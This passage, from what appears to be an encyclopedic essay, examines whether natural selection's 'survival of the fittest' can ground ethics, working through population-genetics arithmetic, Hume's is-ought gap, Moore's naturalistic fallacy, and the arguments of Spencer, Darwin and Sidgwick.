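# Survival of the fittest: ethical principle or descriptive law of natural selection?

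## What the question asks

"Survival of the fittest" is the popular name for natural selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more descendants in a given environment become more common there. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase in 1864, and Charles Darwin adopted it soon afterwards. The process occurs in human populations as well as in those of other species. Since the 1850s, some writers have taken it, or the direction in which they believe it runs, as a guide to how people ought to act. They argue that because the fit outlast the unfit everywhere in nature, people should help this along, or at least not stand in its way. Critics reply that natural selection is a fact about how populations change, and that no guidance on how to act follows from it.

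The quarrel turns on a small amount of biology and a smaller amount of logic.

### Selection and fitness

The usual statement of natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. His 1978 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, has three conditions. Individuals within a species differ from one another. Some of the variation is heritable, so offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Different variants also leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. Darwin illustrated the process with wolves. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their pups inherit the long legs, and over many generations the trait spreads through the population. Without heredity, it would not spread this way. If some wolves had long legs only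 because they ate well as pups, they might still leave more offspring than the others, but those offspring would not inherit the long legs.

In this setting, fitness is a number. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* defines the absolute fitness of a genotype (a genetic type) as the expected number of offspring of an individual of that type. Survival matters only as a means to producing offspring. A long-lived animal that never breeds leaves nothing for selection to act on, while a short-lived one with many offspring may be very fit. Fitness also doesn't imply health or merit. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* defines the absolute fitness of a viral clade (a branch of the virus's family tree) as the growth rate of the number of infections, so the fittest strain is the one whose infections are multiplying fastest.

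The three-part summary is a simplification. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) shows this with a population in which every individual splits into two, type A every day and type B every second day. All of them leave two offspring, so a plain count shows no differences in fitness. Yet A doubles each day while B grows by a factor of about 1.41, and A takes over the population. Biologists handle such cases by counting offspring per unit of time. This adjustment is needed for species with overlapping generations, including humans, but mostly not for annual plants. It only changes what is counted, and the simple version is enough to show what kind of statement the theory is.

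### Two variants over ten generations

Suppose that variants A and B each make up half of a population, that offspring take after a single parent, and that A individuals leave 1.2 offspring on average against 1.0 for B. Out of 1,000 individuals, the 500 As leave 600 offspring and the 500 Bs leave 500. A's share of the next generation is therefore 600 out of 1,100, or 54.5%. The general rule is

p′ = p · w_A / w̄

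Here p is A's share of the population now, p′ is its share in the next generation, and w_A and w_B are the fitnesses of A and B. The population's mean fitness, w̄ ("w-bar"), is p · w_A + (1 − p) · w_B. In the example w̄ is 1.1, so p′ is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, which again gives 0.545. A spreads because its fitness of 1.2 is above the mean of 1.1.

The ratio of A to B is easier to follow over many generations, because the average cancels out. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a set of population-genetics course notes, uses this shortcut. Each generation multiplies the ratio by 1.2. Ten generations multiply it by 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.19, so there are about six As for every B, and A's share is about 86%.

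Now let the climate change, so that B leaves 1.2 offspring and A leaves 1.0. The organisms themselves need not have altered in any way. A's share drops from 86% to 84% in a single generation, is back at 50% after ten, and stands at 14% after ten more. The philosophers Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagine something similar happening from year to year: one type leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold ones, and its rival does the reverse. One warm year and one cold year, in either order, put the ratio back where it started. (They devised the case for a different argument, about how to tell selection from chance.)

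Selection need not improve a population, even when improvement is measured in offspring. If A has a fitness of 0.9 and B has 0.75, A's share rises to the same 54.5% while the population shrinks from 1,000 to 825. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* distinguishes absolute fitness, which predicts a type's numbers, from relative fitness, which predicts how its share changes against a rival's. Selection can also cause the decline. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with seeing that selection can lower mean fitness when the fitness of each type depends on how common the types are. Suppose A always leaves 0.2 more offspring than B, but does so by grabbing food, so that each type's average falls by 0.5 as A goes from very rare to universal. A population of Bs grows,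 because each leaves 1.2 offspring. Once A has invaded and taken over, each individual leaves only 0.9 and the population shrinks.

Selection also does not always leave only one variant. When individuals with one copy of each of two gene variants leave the most offspring, selection keeps both variants in the population at stable proportions. Chance also changes the variants' shares in every real population, so the formula describes a tendency and cannot predict exactly when changes will happen.

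The calculation uses only shares and offspring counts, not a judgement that A is better or worse than B. Every figure would stay the same if we called A "generous" and B "cruel", or the other way round. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore observed in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that "survival of the fittest" means "merely the survival of the fittest to survive". He added that if the earth gradually cooled, a species that we think infinitely lower than ourselves might outlast us, and Darwin's theory would explain that equally well.

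### Laws and principles

The rule for p′ is a descriptive law, which is a general statement of what happens under given conditions. An ethical principle is a general statement of what is good or what people ought to do. English uses "law" for both, and John Stuart Mill, in *Nature* (1874), thought that this double meaning caused much bad moral reasoning. He wrote that the law of gravitation concerns what is, while the criminal law and the law of honour concern what ought to be. He thought the French political theorist Montesquieu had confused the two when he remarked that matter and animals keep their laws much more strictly than man keeps his, as if it were a paradox that things always are what they are while people are not always what they ought to be.

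People can violate an ethical principle, but they cannot violate a descriptive law. Mill gives the example of someone who walks into a powder magazine without thinking about the explosive force of gunpowder and is blown up. The explosion was an instance of a law of nature, even if we say that he disobeyed that law. Likewise, a couple who decide against having children do not break Darwin's law, because their zero is averaged with everyone else's number of children. The law also still applies in a society that feeds its sick, which has changed the environment and therefore the fitnesses w_A and w_B. So anyone who complains that medicine or charity "interferes with natural selection" can only be objecting that the results are worse than those of doing nothing, and that is a value judgement which needs its own defence.

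Exceptions also count differently for a descriptive law and an ethical principle. If a population met all the conditions and its shares kept departing from what the formula predicts by more than chance allows, biologists would have to conclude that they had measured something wrongly or that the formula was false. By contrast, a broken promise is not evidence against the principle that people should keep their promises.

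Mill still thought the laws of nature could help people decide how to act. People can't avoid obeying these laws, but they can study them and choose which ones to use. A man who falls off a narrow bridge is obeying the law of gravitation, but he could have crossed safely by attending to the laws of equilibrium. Mill counted this as prudence, which helps people achieve their aims, whether good or bad.

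### From "is" to "ought"

More than a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1740) identified the key step, from "is" to "ought", in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that in every system of morality he had met, the author makes ordinary observations about God or human affairs for some time, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it, a change that is easy to miss. Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume asked writers to explain it and give a reason why it should follow from statements of an entirely different kind.

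A few pages earlier, Hume had given an example that would fit in a book on natural selection. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows up beneath it, overtops it and eventually kills it. Hume argued that this case contains every relation found in the murder of a parent, since the oak causes the sapling's existence and the sapling causes the oak's destruction. Yet nobody considers the sapling guilty. He rejected the reply that the sapling lacks a will, arguing that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. He concluded that reason does not discover guilt in the relations themselves. One can reject his own theory, which traces moral distinctions to feeling, and still accept the point about the missing step.

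Logicians can state the point without any theory of the moral sentiments. A valid argument is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and this argument is not valid:

1. Variant A leaves more descendants than variant B.
2. Therefore people ought to favour A.

One can accept the first line and deny the second without contradicting oneself. Validity requires an extra line:

1. Variant A leaves more descendants than variant B.
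2. People ought to favour whichever variant leaves more descendants.
3. Therefore people ought to favour A.

The added line is a bridge premise, an evaluative statement that connects a fact about evolution to a conclusion about what is good or right. Biology can establish the first line but not the second. Writing the bridge premise down allows others to test it, and this one has implications that are hard to accept. It implies that people should favour B after the change of climate and, when applied to viruses, that they should favour the strain spreading fastest. A defender may restrict the premise to human beings or to the very long run, but each restriction is a further choice about what matters, which offspring counts cannot settle.

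The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics* attributes an argument of this form to Spencer, whose real position was less simple. Natural selection will ensure the survival of the fittest. A certain person is starving because he is ill, old and poor. Therefore others ought not to help him, so that the survival of the fittest is guaranteed. The argument is missing a premise, which would have to equate the ability to survive with moral goodness. It also treats survival of the fittest first as a law and then as a policy. If selection will ensure the result, the result does not depend on anyone withholding food.

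Arguments for kindness have the same gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one that Darwin might have accepted: a child is starving, its parents cannot feed it and are wretched, therefore other people ought to provide food. As it stands, this is no more valid than the argument for letting the old man starve. The two arguments differ in their unstated premises. Most people will readily grant that they ought to relieve such misery when they can, but few will grant that the weak ought to die. Hume's observation shows that the disagreement is over these premises, though it does not by itself refute either argument.

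### Four claims about evolution and morality

People who have established one connection between evolution and morality often believe that they have established another. Four claims in particular need separating.

The mildest claim is that evolution explains morality, for example that natural selection helped to produce human sympathy, resentment of cheats, or the capacity to follow norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls this morality in the empirical sense, meaning what people feel and judge, and contrasts it with the normative sense, meaning how we ought to live. Many people believe that they owe more to their relatives than to strangers. An inherited tendency to favour kin may partly explain this belief, but whether they do owe more is a separate question. The entry also cites likely adaptations in other animals, such as the tendency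 of male lions to kill unrelated cubs when they take over a pride, and philandering by male superb fairy wrens. If humans had similar tendencies for similar reasons, that would not be an argument for acting on them. Some philosophers argue instead that the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs gives us reason to doubt them, but that would not by itself establish how we ought to live.

Another claim is that evolutionary theory can show what is achievable and how. Moore allowed that the theory might help ethics in this way, and complained that hardly anyone was content with so humble a role for it. If human altruism evolved to favour one's own group, anyone who wants people to care more about outsiders has good reason to find out how strong that tendency is and what weakens it. Evolutionary biology can also show that a premise of a moral argument is false, as it can with the biological claims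 racists have relied on, but it doesn't supply the moral aim in either case.

Some writers treat evolution as a criterion of the good, meaning a sign by which people can recognise good things rather than what makes them good. One might hold, for example, that pleasure is the only good and that more evolved conduct always brings more of it. Moore found no fallacy in this kind of view, but he thought it required a lot of argument. Its defender must first settle what is good and then show that evolution reliably goes along with it, and would by then hardly need the sign. The looser belief that evolution has been progress on the whole has a similar problem. Even if it is true, some products of evolution may be no better than what they replaced, or worse, and only ethical argument can show which.

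The boldest claim is that "good" means "favoured by evolution", or that we ought to move in the direction of evolution just because it is the direction of evolution. This claim is the main target of Moore's charge of a "naturalistic fallacy", his name for identifying goodness with some other property.

When people dispute whether survival of the fittest is an ethical principle, they are disputing the criterion or the command. Using success as the criterion of goodness differs from treating it as a sign of goodness, and the difference matters when the climate changes and B begins to overtake A. Someone who had read A's success as a sign of its goodness would have to ask whether the sign was reliable, and would need some other standard to find out. Someone for whom "good" means "favoured by selection" would simply conclude that A was good until the climate changed and that B is good now.

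## Spencer and Darwin, 1851–1879

Spencer had a theory of human progress before Darwin published anything on natural selection. His *Social Statics* came out in 1851, eight years before the *Origin of Species*, and it contains the two passages that critics most often quote against him. Both passages rest on an account of adaptation in which the death of the unfit plays a secondary part.

### Adaptation by use and disuse

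Spencer wrote that all evil comes from a poor fit between a living thing and its conditions. A shrub sickens in bad soil for the same general reason that an emigrant grieves for home. He added that a poor fit always tends to correct itself, because faculties grow when circumstances exercise them and shrink when they don't. A blacksmith's arm thickens with work, and greyhounds that lost their breath on the high plateaus of the Andes acquired better lungs over the generations.

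Spencer applied this to morals. He argued that early humans lived by preying on others, and that growing numbers then forced people to live side by side. Society, in his view, needs people who can satisfy their desires without reducing anyone else's ability to do the same. Most people are not yet like that, and Spencer blamed crime, the tricks of trade and the quarrels of nations on traits left over from the predatory life. Since social life exercises sympathy and gives less occasion for aggression, he concluded that these traits must eventually vanish. He thought this was as certain as the death of all men, and wrote, "so surely must man become perfect".

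Spencer's certainty is not justified. An arm thickens with work only up to a point, but his argument requires improvement to continue until adaptation is complete. It also requires parents to pass their gains on to their children. The greyhounds are one of his better examples, but natural selection would explain them equally well if dogs with good lungs left more pups.

Even in 1851, Spencer relied on a separate moral bridge premise. He took it as generally admitted that God wills human happiness. He held that people are happy when they exercise their faculties, and that in a society everyone can do so only if each leaves the others equal room. From this he derived his "law of equal freedom", under which each person's liberty ends where it would infringe the equal liberty of others. Adaptation was the means by which people would come to live happily under this law.

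### The attack on poor relief

Under the English poor law, parishes taxed householders to support the destitute. Spencer wanted to end this, and some of his reasons had nothing to do with fitness. He believed that landowners had robbed most people of their share in the earth and that relief disguised the theft: "Parish pay is hush-money." He also thought that compulsory giving deadened sympathy, which he believed civilisation depended on most. He wrote that a man who has paid the tax tells the beggar at his door to go to the parish, and feels he has done his duty.

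Spencer's notorious argument follows. He argued that predators shorten the suffering of the old and sickly members of a herd by killing them, and keep the breed sound, and he saw the same "stern discipline" in human life. He admitted that it seems hard for a sick labourer to go hungry, or for widows and orphans to be left to struggle for life or death, but he held that such hardships benefit humanity as a whole. He wrote that in the natural order "society is constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile, slow, vacillating, faithless members", and that the poor law stops this and encourages the reckless to multiply. In a later chapter, written against laws on medical practice and public health, he described nature as putting everyone on trial and wrote that if people are not "sufficiently complete to live", "they die, and it is best they should ...".

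Spencer conflated two ways in which hardship might improve a population. It might change people, by frightening the lazy into work and teaching the imprudent to save, or it might remove them. The threat of hunger could conceivably train an idle man, but it cannot train a small orphan or a labourer disabled by illness. In their case, hardship could improve the population only by removing them, so all of the supposed benefit would go to other people.

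Spencer qualified both passages immediately. Liberty Matters' *Spencer on Poverty* (2014), part of an online discussion among writers sympathetic to him, accuses his critics of dishonesty or inexcusable sloppiness for omitting these qualifications. Spencer approved of charity that helps people to help themselves, and he thought victims of accident and fraud were among those who deserve it. Even a spendthrift might have another chance after severe hardship. He thought it proper for people's spontaneous sympathy to soften the process, as long as nobody was forced to contribute. Liberty Matters' *Spencer's Defense of the Poor* (2014) points out that elsewhere in the book he rebuked the "respectable citizen" who lectures the poor on their vices from an easy chair.

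These passages refute the charge that Spencer opposed all help for the poor. But his policy was still harsh. If private charity failed, he would have let a destitute person starve rather than tax others to help.

They also show that Spencer had an answer to the logical objection that the case of the starving old man seemed to need a premise equating survival with goodness. His premise was about suffering. He claimed that compulsory relief would fill the world with "those to whom life will bring most pain" and so cause more misery than it prevented. This argument at least has the right form, since it gives a reason to care about the outcome. But it depends on the claim that the people whom poverty kills are those least capable of happiness, or those whose children would be. Spencer's own account of land ownership undermines that claim. If theft had cut most of the population off from the means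 of living, poverty was poor evidence that anyone was incapable.

### How Darwin came to use the phrase

The phrase first appeared in the October 1864 instalment of Spencer's *Principles of Biology*, where he said it was what Darwin had called natural selection. Spencer coined it in response to reading the *Origin*, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, which publishes Darwin's letters. People often credit Darwin with it instead.

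The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, persuaded Darwin to adopt the phrase "survival of the fittest". In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, Wallace complained that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding the theory. One reviewer had objected that selection needs an intelligent chooser to watch over it, and the French philosopher Paul Janet had said much the same. Wallace blamed the word "selection" and Darwin's habit of writing about nature as if it had preferences. He called "survival of the fittest" "the plain expression of the facts" and "natural selection" an inaccurate metaphor, since nature does less to select the best variations than to exterminate the worst. He also noted that Darwin used "natural selection" sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change this produces.

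In *To A. R. Wallace 5 July* (1866), Darwin agreed with Wallace about the advantages of "survival of the fittest" but objected that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. He still saw some value in "natural selection" because it linked nature's selection with the breeder's. That term was also already in wide use at home and abroad, and he joked that its fate must depend on the survival of the fittest. He kept it and added Spencer's phrase alongside it in the fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869), where the phrase appears in the heading of the fourth chapter, seven times in that chapter's text and six times elsewhere.

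Wallace wanted to remove the suggestion that a mind was choosing. The new phrase did this, but "fittest" sounds like praise in ordinary English. The English philosopher James Martineau soon took it that way, describing the theory as the "survivorship of the better". In April 1872 he argued that competition can do nothing unless there is a better and a worse for it to act on, and that this implied a world arranged for progress by a directing will.

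Spencer, in *Mr. Martineau on Evolution* (1872), replied that these were Martineau's words and that the law was the survival of the fittest. He said biologists could state the whole theory in physical terms, without mentioning competition or anything better or worse. He denied that the fittest are generally the best or the strongest. They are those whose constitution suits them to thrive in their conditions, and "very often that which, humanly speaking, is inferiority, causes the survival". Size, strength and intelligence, he argued, reduce an organism's fertility, so a species that does not need them for its way of life benefits from losing them. Parasites are often degraded descendants of more complex animals, and Spencer believed that there were more species of parasites than of all other animals combined. He had coined the phrase himself, and said he had chosen "fittest" for this reason.

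The reply settles what Spencer meant by the phrase in 1872. It also weakens the argument of *Social Statics*. If inferiority often causes survival, the death of the poor does not show that the survivors are wiser, kinder or happier than those who died. To support that conclusion, someone would have to show that the conditions of English life favoured wiser, kinder or happier people.

### The argument of *The Data of Ethics*

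*The Data of Ethics* (1879) is Spencer's fullest account of how evolution bears on right and wrong. He published it before finishing the volumes on sociology that were meant to precede it, because he feared that his health would fail before he reached ethics, the part of his system that the rest was meant to serve. Moral rules were losing the authority of their supposed sacred origin, and he wanted to give them a scientific basis before they decayed. His argument in 1851 had rested on God's will, but the 1879 book does not use it as a premise.

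Spencer defined conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, which excludes purposeless movements such as those of an epileptic fit. Most conduct has no moral character. Whether someone walks to a waterfall or along the shore normally makes no moral difference, but it does if a companion has already seen the shore or is too weak for the longer path. Because moral conduct shades into the rest in this way, Spencer thought ethics had to start from conduct as a whole, including that of animals.

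Spencer next claimed that more evolved conduct produces more life. An infusorium swims about at random, and how long it lives depends on chance. A somewhat more complex rotifer survives longer because it draws food towards itself and anchors itself by its tail. Spencer estimated life by "multiplying its length into its breadth", where breadth means the amount and variety of activity. He included breadth because an oyster, safe in its shell, may outlive a cuttlefish that does far more in any given time.

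Spencer gave no unit for breadth, and without one the product of length and breadth can rank either animal higher. Suppose an oyster lives ten years and a cuttlefish two. If the cuttlefish is eight times as active, it has more life, by 16 to 10. If it is four times as active, the oyster has more, by 10 to 8. Spencer did not calculate his ranking, though it may match our impressions of the two animals.

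The quantity of life also differs from fitness. By Spencer's figures, a cod must lay a million eggs for two of its offspring to reach spawning age. An elephant has few calves and looks after them for years. If both populations are steady, a pair of either species leaves on average two offspring that live to breed, so the two species are equal by number of descendants. Spencer nevertheless ranks the elephant far higher because it lives longer and does more. "More evolved" in his ethics therefore means something different from "favoured by selection".

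Spencer extends the account to the rearing of young, which also grows more elaborate from fish to birds and mammals, and then to relations between creatures. In the struggle for existence, a hawk feeds its brood by killing small birds. Spencer counts such conduct as imperfectly evolved because one creature succeeds at the expense of others. Conduct reaches its limit only when each individual can live fully and raise children without preventing others from doing so, which requires "permanently peaceful societies". It rises higher still when people actively help one another.

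Spencer defined the highest form of conduct as the one that makes the total of life greatest. Selection need not produce such conduct, since the food-grabbing variant described earlier spreads even though it shrinks the population. Spencer therefore needed another reason to expect real societies to approach his limit, and he found it in his theory of inheritance.

In the third chapter Spencer argued that "good" means well adapted to an end. A good knife cuts, a good umbrella keeps out the rain and a good jump achieves its purpose. He applied the same meaning to conduct, arguing that people approve of acts that preserve the agent's life, acts that rear children well and, most emphatically, acts that help other people to live fully. He had just described these kinds of conduct as more evolved, and he concluded that "good" is the name we give to relatively more evolved conduct.

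On its own, this argument would be weak. Unless the end is worth pursuing, an act adapted to it is good only in the way a knife is good, as an effective means. A burglar's jump may be perfectly adapted to getting him over a wall, but that doesn't show that he ought to go over it.

Spencer saw that he needed something more. He asked whether the judgement that life-preserving conduct is good rested on an assumption, and answered that it rested on one "of extreme significance": that life is worth living. A pessimist who thinks existence a misfortune should condemn whatever prolongs it, and should regard evolution itself as a mistake. Spencer then claimed that optimists and pessimists agree about the test. Both hold that life is good if it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling" and bad if it doesn't, and they differ only over whether it does. With this in place, the argument runs:

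1. More evolved conduct produces more life, in the agent, in offspring and in other people.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
3. Conduct is good if its total effects are pleasurable, and bad if they are painful.
4. Therefore more evolved conduct is good.

The third line, the bridge premise, concerns pleasure. If the second line were false, and life on the whole brought more pain than pleasure, the same premise would count against evolved conduct. In this argument, survival is valuable only as a condition of enjoyment. Spencer thus uses more evolved conduct as a criterion of the good, although his earlier remark about the meaning of "good" sounds bolder, and readers since Moore have disagreed about how much weight to give it.

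For the conclusion to hold of conduct in general, the second line must mean that additional life usually brings additional enjoyment. It is not enough that life brings more pleasure than pain on average, because a particular increase in life, such as extra years of incurable illness, could still bring only pain.

Spencer defended the third line by imagining that acts had the opposite effects. He argued that we would not condemn assault if wounds felt pleasant and increased the victim's powers, or treat theft as a crime if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and brightened his prospects. Nor, he argued, would we praise nurses if nursing the sick always made them worse. He compared people who value virtue for itself to misers who have forgotten what money is for.

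The examples make a strong case that pleasure and pain matter morally, but they do not show that nothing else does. Someone may think life worth living partly for knowledge or friendship, and value these beyond the pleasure they give. Such a person belongs to neither of Spencer's two parties. The only alternative he considered was the belief that humans exist to be miserable for their creator's satisfaction, and he dismissed those who held it as devil-worshippers.

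### Why inheritance mattered

This was a form of utilitarianism, the view that right conduct is whatever produces the most happiness. In an 1863 letter to Mill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, Spencer accepted happiness as the ultimate end but denied that people should aim at it directly. He thought moral science should work out from "the laws of life" which kinds of action necessarily tend to produce happiness, and that people should then follow the resulting rules without estimating the consequences each time. The most important of these rules was equal freedom.

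Spencer relied on the inheritance of acquired traits to explain how people would come to follow them. This idea, usually called Lamarckism after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, holds that changes an organism acquires through use can pass to its offspring. In Spencer's account, people learn to associate certain kinds of action with pleasure or pain, and come to approve or disapprove of them. Their children inherit a trace of these feelings. Over many generations the traces build up into moral intuitions, so a person feels that cheating is wrong without working out the harm it does.

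If inheritance works this way, a society that gives people constant practice in cooperation will breed more cooperative people, and moral progress follows from ordinary social life. Natural selection does not guarantee such progress. The children of a man who learns prudence through hardship must learn it again, unless people naturally inclined to prudence also leave more offspring. If the imprudent have more children, selection will favour imprudence. Parents can teach what they have learned, but they can teach bad habits as well as good ones.

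Lamarckism was a respectable view at the time. The historian Peter Bowler, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that Spencer and Darwin both thought evolution worked through inherited habit and natural selection together. Spencer later argued that habit gradually takes over from selection as mental and moral capacities develop. Biologists have since abandoned the inheritance of habits as he understood it, which removed the main support for his prediction of moral progress. The bridge premise is unaffected, since pleasure may be good however heredity works, but one can no longer assume that evolution is moving people towards what is pleasant for everyone.

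### Darwin on the moral sense

Darwin's main question in *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871) was how a creature could come to have a conscience. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience as soon as its intellect had developed nearly as far as ours.

Darwin's explanation of the moral sense starts with animals that enjoy one another's company, feel some sympathy and perform services for their group. If such an animal could also remember and reflect, it would look back on what it had done. Hunger or anger may briefly overpower its social instincts, but these desires fade once satisfied and the social instincts persist. The animal then feels that it has acted against a lasting instinct. Darwin imagined a swallow that abandons her late brood because the urge to migrate is strongest in autumn. If she could remember her chicks after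 the journey, she would feel agonizing remorse. Language then lets a community tell its members what it expects of them, and habit strengthens their obedience.

Darwin saw that selection could not easily explain the social instincts, because the bravest men, who risk their lives for their comrades, would on average die earlier and leave fewer children than the selfish. He suggested that people first learned to help others because they received help in return, and that the love of praise and the fear of blame encouraged them even more. He also argued that a tribe with many loyal and courageous members would defeat other tribes, so these qualities would spread even if they gave no advantage within the tribe.

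None of this makes the instincts right. Darwin remarked that people who grew up under the conditions of hive-bees would have a different conscience from ours, and that unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do.

At one point Darwin did move towards a moral standard. He argued that the social instincts had developed more for the "general good" of the community than for its general happiness. He defined the general good as the means by which the greatest number of individuals can grow up in full vigour and health, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions they face. Since these instincts had the same origin in humans and other animals, he thought it advisable, if practicable, to use the general good as the test of morality for both. He added that political ethics might require some limits on this definition.

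The common origin does not support Darwin's proposal, because one can accept that an instinct developed by promoting vigour and numbers and still believe that people should now aim at happiness or justice. Darwin's standard also differs from Spencer's. Spencer's premise favours a small, contented community over a larger one that is healthy but miserable, while Darwin's definition seems to favour the larger one. Darwin softened the contrast by observing that welfare and happiness usually go together.

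### Darwin on aid to the weak

Wallace had argued in 1864 that human sympathy for the less able stops natural selection. Liberty Matters (2014) notes that he credited *Social Statics* with suggesting the idea to him. Darwin wrote in the *Descent* that savages soon lose the weak in body or mind, whereas civilised people build asylums, pass poor laws and use medicine to keep everyone alive as long as possible. He added that vaccination had saved thousands who would once have died of smallpox. The weak therefore have children, he argued, and nobody who has bred domestic animals will doubt that this is "highly injurious to the race of man".

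Darwin nevertheless went on to defend such aid. He wrote that the impulse to help the helpless comes from sympathy, and that people could not suppress it, even for strictly rational reasons, without damaging "the noblest part of our nature". He argued that a surgeon may harden himself during an operation because he knows he is acting for the patient's good, but that neglecting the weak on purpose would do a great and certain evil now for a benefit that might never come. He concluded that people must put up with the bad effects of the weak surviving and having children.

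Spencer had used the same comparison twenty years earlier for the opposite purpose. He likened supporters of the poor law to a surgeon who lets a disease run its course because he cannot bear to inflict pain. Darwin's version is better, because a surgeon's patient suffers in the hope of recovering, while a pauper who starves for the good of the race gains nothing.

Parts of the chapter are still hard for Darwin's defenders to explain. His belief that aid harms the race rests largely on an analogy with livestock. But breeders select for traits they have already decided to value, and they control their animals' conditions, while illness and poverty in Victorian England had many causes besides heredity. He also quoted, with little sign of disapproval, the essayist W. R. Greg's complaint that the careless Irish multiplied faster than the frugal Scots. Darwin's reservation was that other checks,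 such as the early deaths of drunkards, worked against this trend. Elsewhere in the book he predicted that the civilised races would exterminate and replace the savage races worldwide within a few centuries. He did not recommend this, but he made the prediction without protest, and in the same passage he placed Africans and Aboriginal Australians closest to the apes.

In the closing chapter of *The Descent of Man*, Darwin advised that people who are markedly inferior in body or mind ought to refrain from marriage, although he called this hope utopian until the laws of inheritance were better known. He thought that humanity must remain subject to a severe struggle if it was to advance further, and that no law or custom should prevent the ablest from succeeding best and raising the most children. Here he used selection to guide policy, assuming without argument that the advance justified the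 struggle. He immediately added that other influences mattered more for the highest part of human nature. He credited natural selection with the social instincts, but thought that habit, reasoning, teaching and religion had done much more to improve people's moral qualities.

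## The first objections and replies, 1876–1898

Spencer's argument in *The Data of Ethics* depended on the premise that pleasure is good. Three years earlier, in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1876) had explained why evolution could not guide conduct without such a premise. He thought the word "evolution" had so much prestige that people accepted practical conclusions from it without noticing which of several doctrines they were relying on. He therefore separated the doctrines and asked what each implied about how to act.

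### Sidgwick on where moral beliefs come from

In its widest sense, the theory of evolution is only the denial that species were created separately. It implies that humans descend from creatures with no moral sense, and that the moral sense developed gradually from simpler feelings and perceptions. Many Victorians expected this to settle disputes in ethics, but Sidgwick thought it could settle none, because every moral principle anyone has held must have developed in the same way. Suppose one person believes that lying is always wrong, and another believes that people should lie when it prevents suffering. Both beliefs developed gradually from something simpler, so that fact cannot show which is false.

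A sceptic might conclude that both are worthless. Sidgwick replied that all our faculties developed over a long time, so this argument would leave us with none to trust, including those that persuaded us of evolution. It also doesn't matter how late a faculty appeared. People grasped higher mathematics long after they had a working conscience, and nobody doubts mathematics for that reason.

This reply shows that the mere fact that moral beliefs evolved does not discredit them. Sidgwick expressly set aside particular theories of how they evolved, and a particular theory might give more reason to doubt them. A man who learns that he distrusts his neighbour only because a hypnotist told him to should reconsider, even though his other beliefs have causes too. Much later, philosophers developed evolutionary debunking arguments, in which they try to show that moral beliefs arose in a comparably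 unreliable way.

### Being and well-being

Most people who speak of evolution also mean progress of some kind. Sidgwick observed that they usually only imply that the qualities that have been increasing are good. If they stated this, they would see that no physical evidence could prove it. For example, Spencer held that living things become more complex, but Sidgwick doubted that anyone would seriously call complexity good in itself. People value it because they expect it to bring happiness. In that case happiness is the standard, and the theory of evolution at most suggests how to achieve it.

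Darwin measured the general good by how many individuals grow up vigorous and healthy, "with all their faculties perfect", rather than by happiness. Sidgwick saw a difficulty in the quoted phrase. If it brings in a separate standard of goodness, Darwin's definition leaves goodness undefined, and if it doesn't, the phrase is superfluous. He set the phrase aside and examined what was left, which he took to be a creature's tendency to preserve itself or its kind.

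If well-being amounted to no more than this, Sidgwick argued, all equally numerous species would be equally good, except that the older and simpler ones would seem better because they have given more evidence that they can last. Among human beings, fertility would matter more than the finest moral and intellectual gifts. His example contrasted "semi-barbarous races" with civilised ones. That comparison rests on Victorian prejudice, but the same argument can be made without it, since a cruel man with ten healthy children would have achieved more of the good than a kind man with none.

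Sidgwick conceded to Darwin that human communities had struggled to survive for most of history, and that the main work of the moral sense had therefore been to enforce the habits without which a society would perish. He even allowed that no other merit could make up for a society's inability to survive. But these concessions do not imply that every improvement makes a society better able to survive. A theatre that falls down is useless however good its acoustics, but an architect still has to consider the acoustics once the building is stable.

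Sidgwick himself believed that well-being is happiness, counted impartially across all sentient beings. Someone who thinks that living well also requires knowledge or friendship would reject that view but could still keep the distinction.

Sidgwick found that evolution gave little practical help even to those who agreed with him about happiness. An advanced organism has specialised parts, so by analogy an advanced society has specialised workers, and a worker who performs one small operation all day may lead a narrower and duller life. Sidgwick refused to sacrifice the worker's happiness to a higher form of social organisation, because it is the worker who feels pleasure and pain. Experts on social progress also disagreed about where it was heading. The French philosopher Auguste Comte expected advanced societies to need more and more regulation, while Spencer wanted government to do little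 except enforce contracts and prevent people from interfering with one another.

The theory also failed to settle an old dispute between utilitarians, who calculate consequences, and moralists, who trust conscience. Spencer believed he had reconciled them by showing that conscience stores the experience of past generations. Sidgwick asked what a person should do when conscience and calculation conflict. One can argue that conscience embodies ages of experience and is safer than any individual's calculation, or that conscious reasoning is the latest stage of the same adaptation and should replace the cruder earlier stages. The account of how conscience evolved does not favour either answer.

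### James on what makes anything useful

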